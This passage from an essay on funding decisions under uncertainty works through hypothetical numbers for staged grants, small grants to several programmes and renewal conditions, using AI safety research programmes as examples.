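Suppose the first stage is as informative as the study that is right 75% of the time, effects are proportional to the money, and the delay does no harm. The staged grant then beats the fallback by (0.2 × 4) + (0.8 × 7.05) = 6.4 units, compared with 4 for giving everything now. If the same evidence would have arrived without the first-stage grant, waiting would be slightly better, at 7.05 units.

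If a foundation's credence in the hopeful reading ranges from 10% to 90%, funding in stages limits its losses but doesn't settle whether the grant is better than the fallback. Relative to the fallback, the full grant is worth between -14 and +18 units, and the staged grant is worth between -4.7 and +15.1.

Staging doesn't help when the harm comes first. Suppose the programme's first publication would do all 10 units of harm on the pessimistic reading, while any benefits would build up evenly as the money is spent. By the time of the renewal decision, the harm has either happened or not, and more money can't add to it. The second stage then looks slightly better than the fallback even after an unfavourable report, so the foundation would always renew and would gain nothing from staging. It would do better to spend the first stage on work that can't do that harm, such as an unpublished trial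 that outsiders review.

Short grants also create problems for the grantee. A researcher may turn down a job with only one year of secure funding, and a manager who needs good results by the renewal date may avoid the questions most likely to produce bad results.

### Small grants to several programmes

The foundation could make small grants to several programmes, rather than testing just one, and give the rest of the money to one that does well. Suppose three programmes each have an independent 55% chance of being worth 30 units per $1 million and are otherwise worth -10, and the small grants reveal which are good. The foundation then has a 91% chance of finding at least one good programme. The remaining money is worth about 28 units per $1 million, compared with 20.1 if the foundation tested only one.

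This gain depends on whether the programmes could fail for different reasons. If all three do harm only when safety research speeds up AI, they succeed or fail together, and testing three is no better than testing one. The foundation would probably learn more from a technical project, a policy group and a training course than from three similar laboratories. But if $50,000 pays a salary for a few months and produces nothing anyone can assess, the staff will have spent time on three grants and learned nothing about any of them.

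### When a stage has answered nothing

A stage can meet all its targets without helping the funder decide whether to renew. Suppose the renewal condition is that the programme trains 20 people, and staff put the chance of this at 90% on the hopeful reading and 86% on the gloomy one. If the programme succeeds, its expected value rises from 12 to 12.4. If it fails, the value drops to 8.6, which is still above the fallback. The foundation would renew the grant either way, and it would learn how competent the grantee is but almost nothing about whether the work does good.

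Before the first payment, the staff can check whether a condition would affect their decision by writing down what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing in every case, they should change the condition or drop the stages. For a programme that tests models, a better condition might be that at least one company delays or changes a release because of a test, and that outside reviewers find no sign that the methods made the models more capable.

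After each stage, funders should return to their list of reasons for not settling on one figure and ask whether the result would have surprised them if either the higher or the lower figure were right. A foundation that uses a range should also compare the old range with the new one. If the range has widened because staff found a new way the spending could do harm, the research hasn't failed, and the finding may be a good reason not to renew the grant. But if the range and the reasons for it haven't changed, the foundation has learned nothing about its main doubt, however good the grantee's report looks.

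Madotto argues in a Bocconi University thesis on entrepreneurs that people who know there are outcomes they can't foresee value information less. In the model, this makes pessimists less likely to start a business, and leads optimists to experiment less and carry on with their projects. An optimistic grant committee could make the same mistake by treating a programme's unknowable effects as a reason both to renew it and to give up on testing it.

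Lewis accepts that some questions may turn out to be hopeless because each discovery reverses the last, with no end in sight. He would stop studying those, as with the hurricanes. The foundation could decide in advance when to stop funding research on a question, such as after two stages in a row leave the range and the reasons for it unchanged. It should then apply its decision rule to the range it has.
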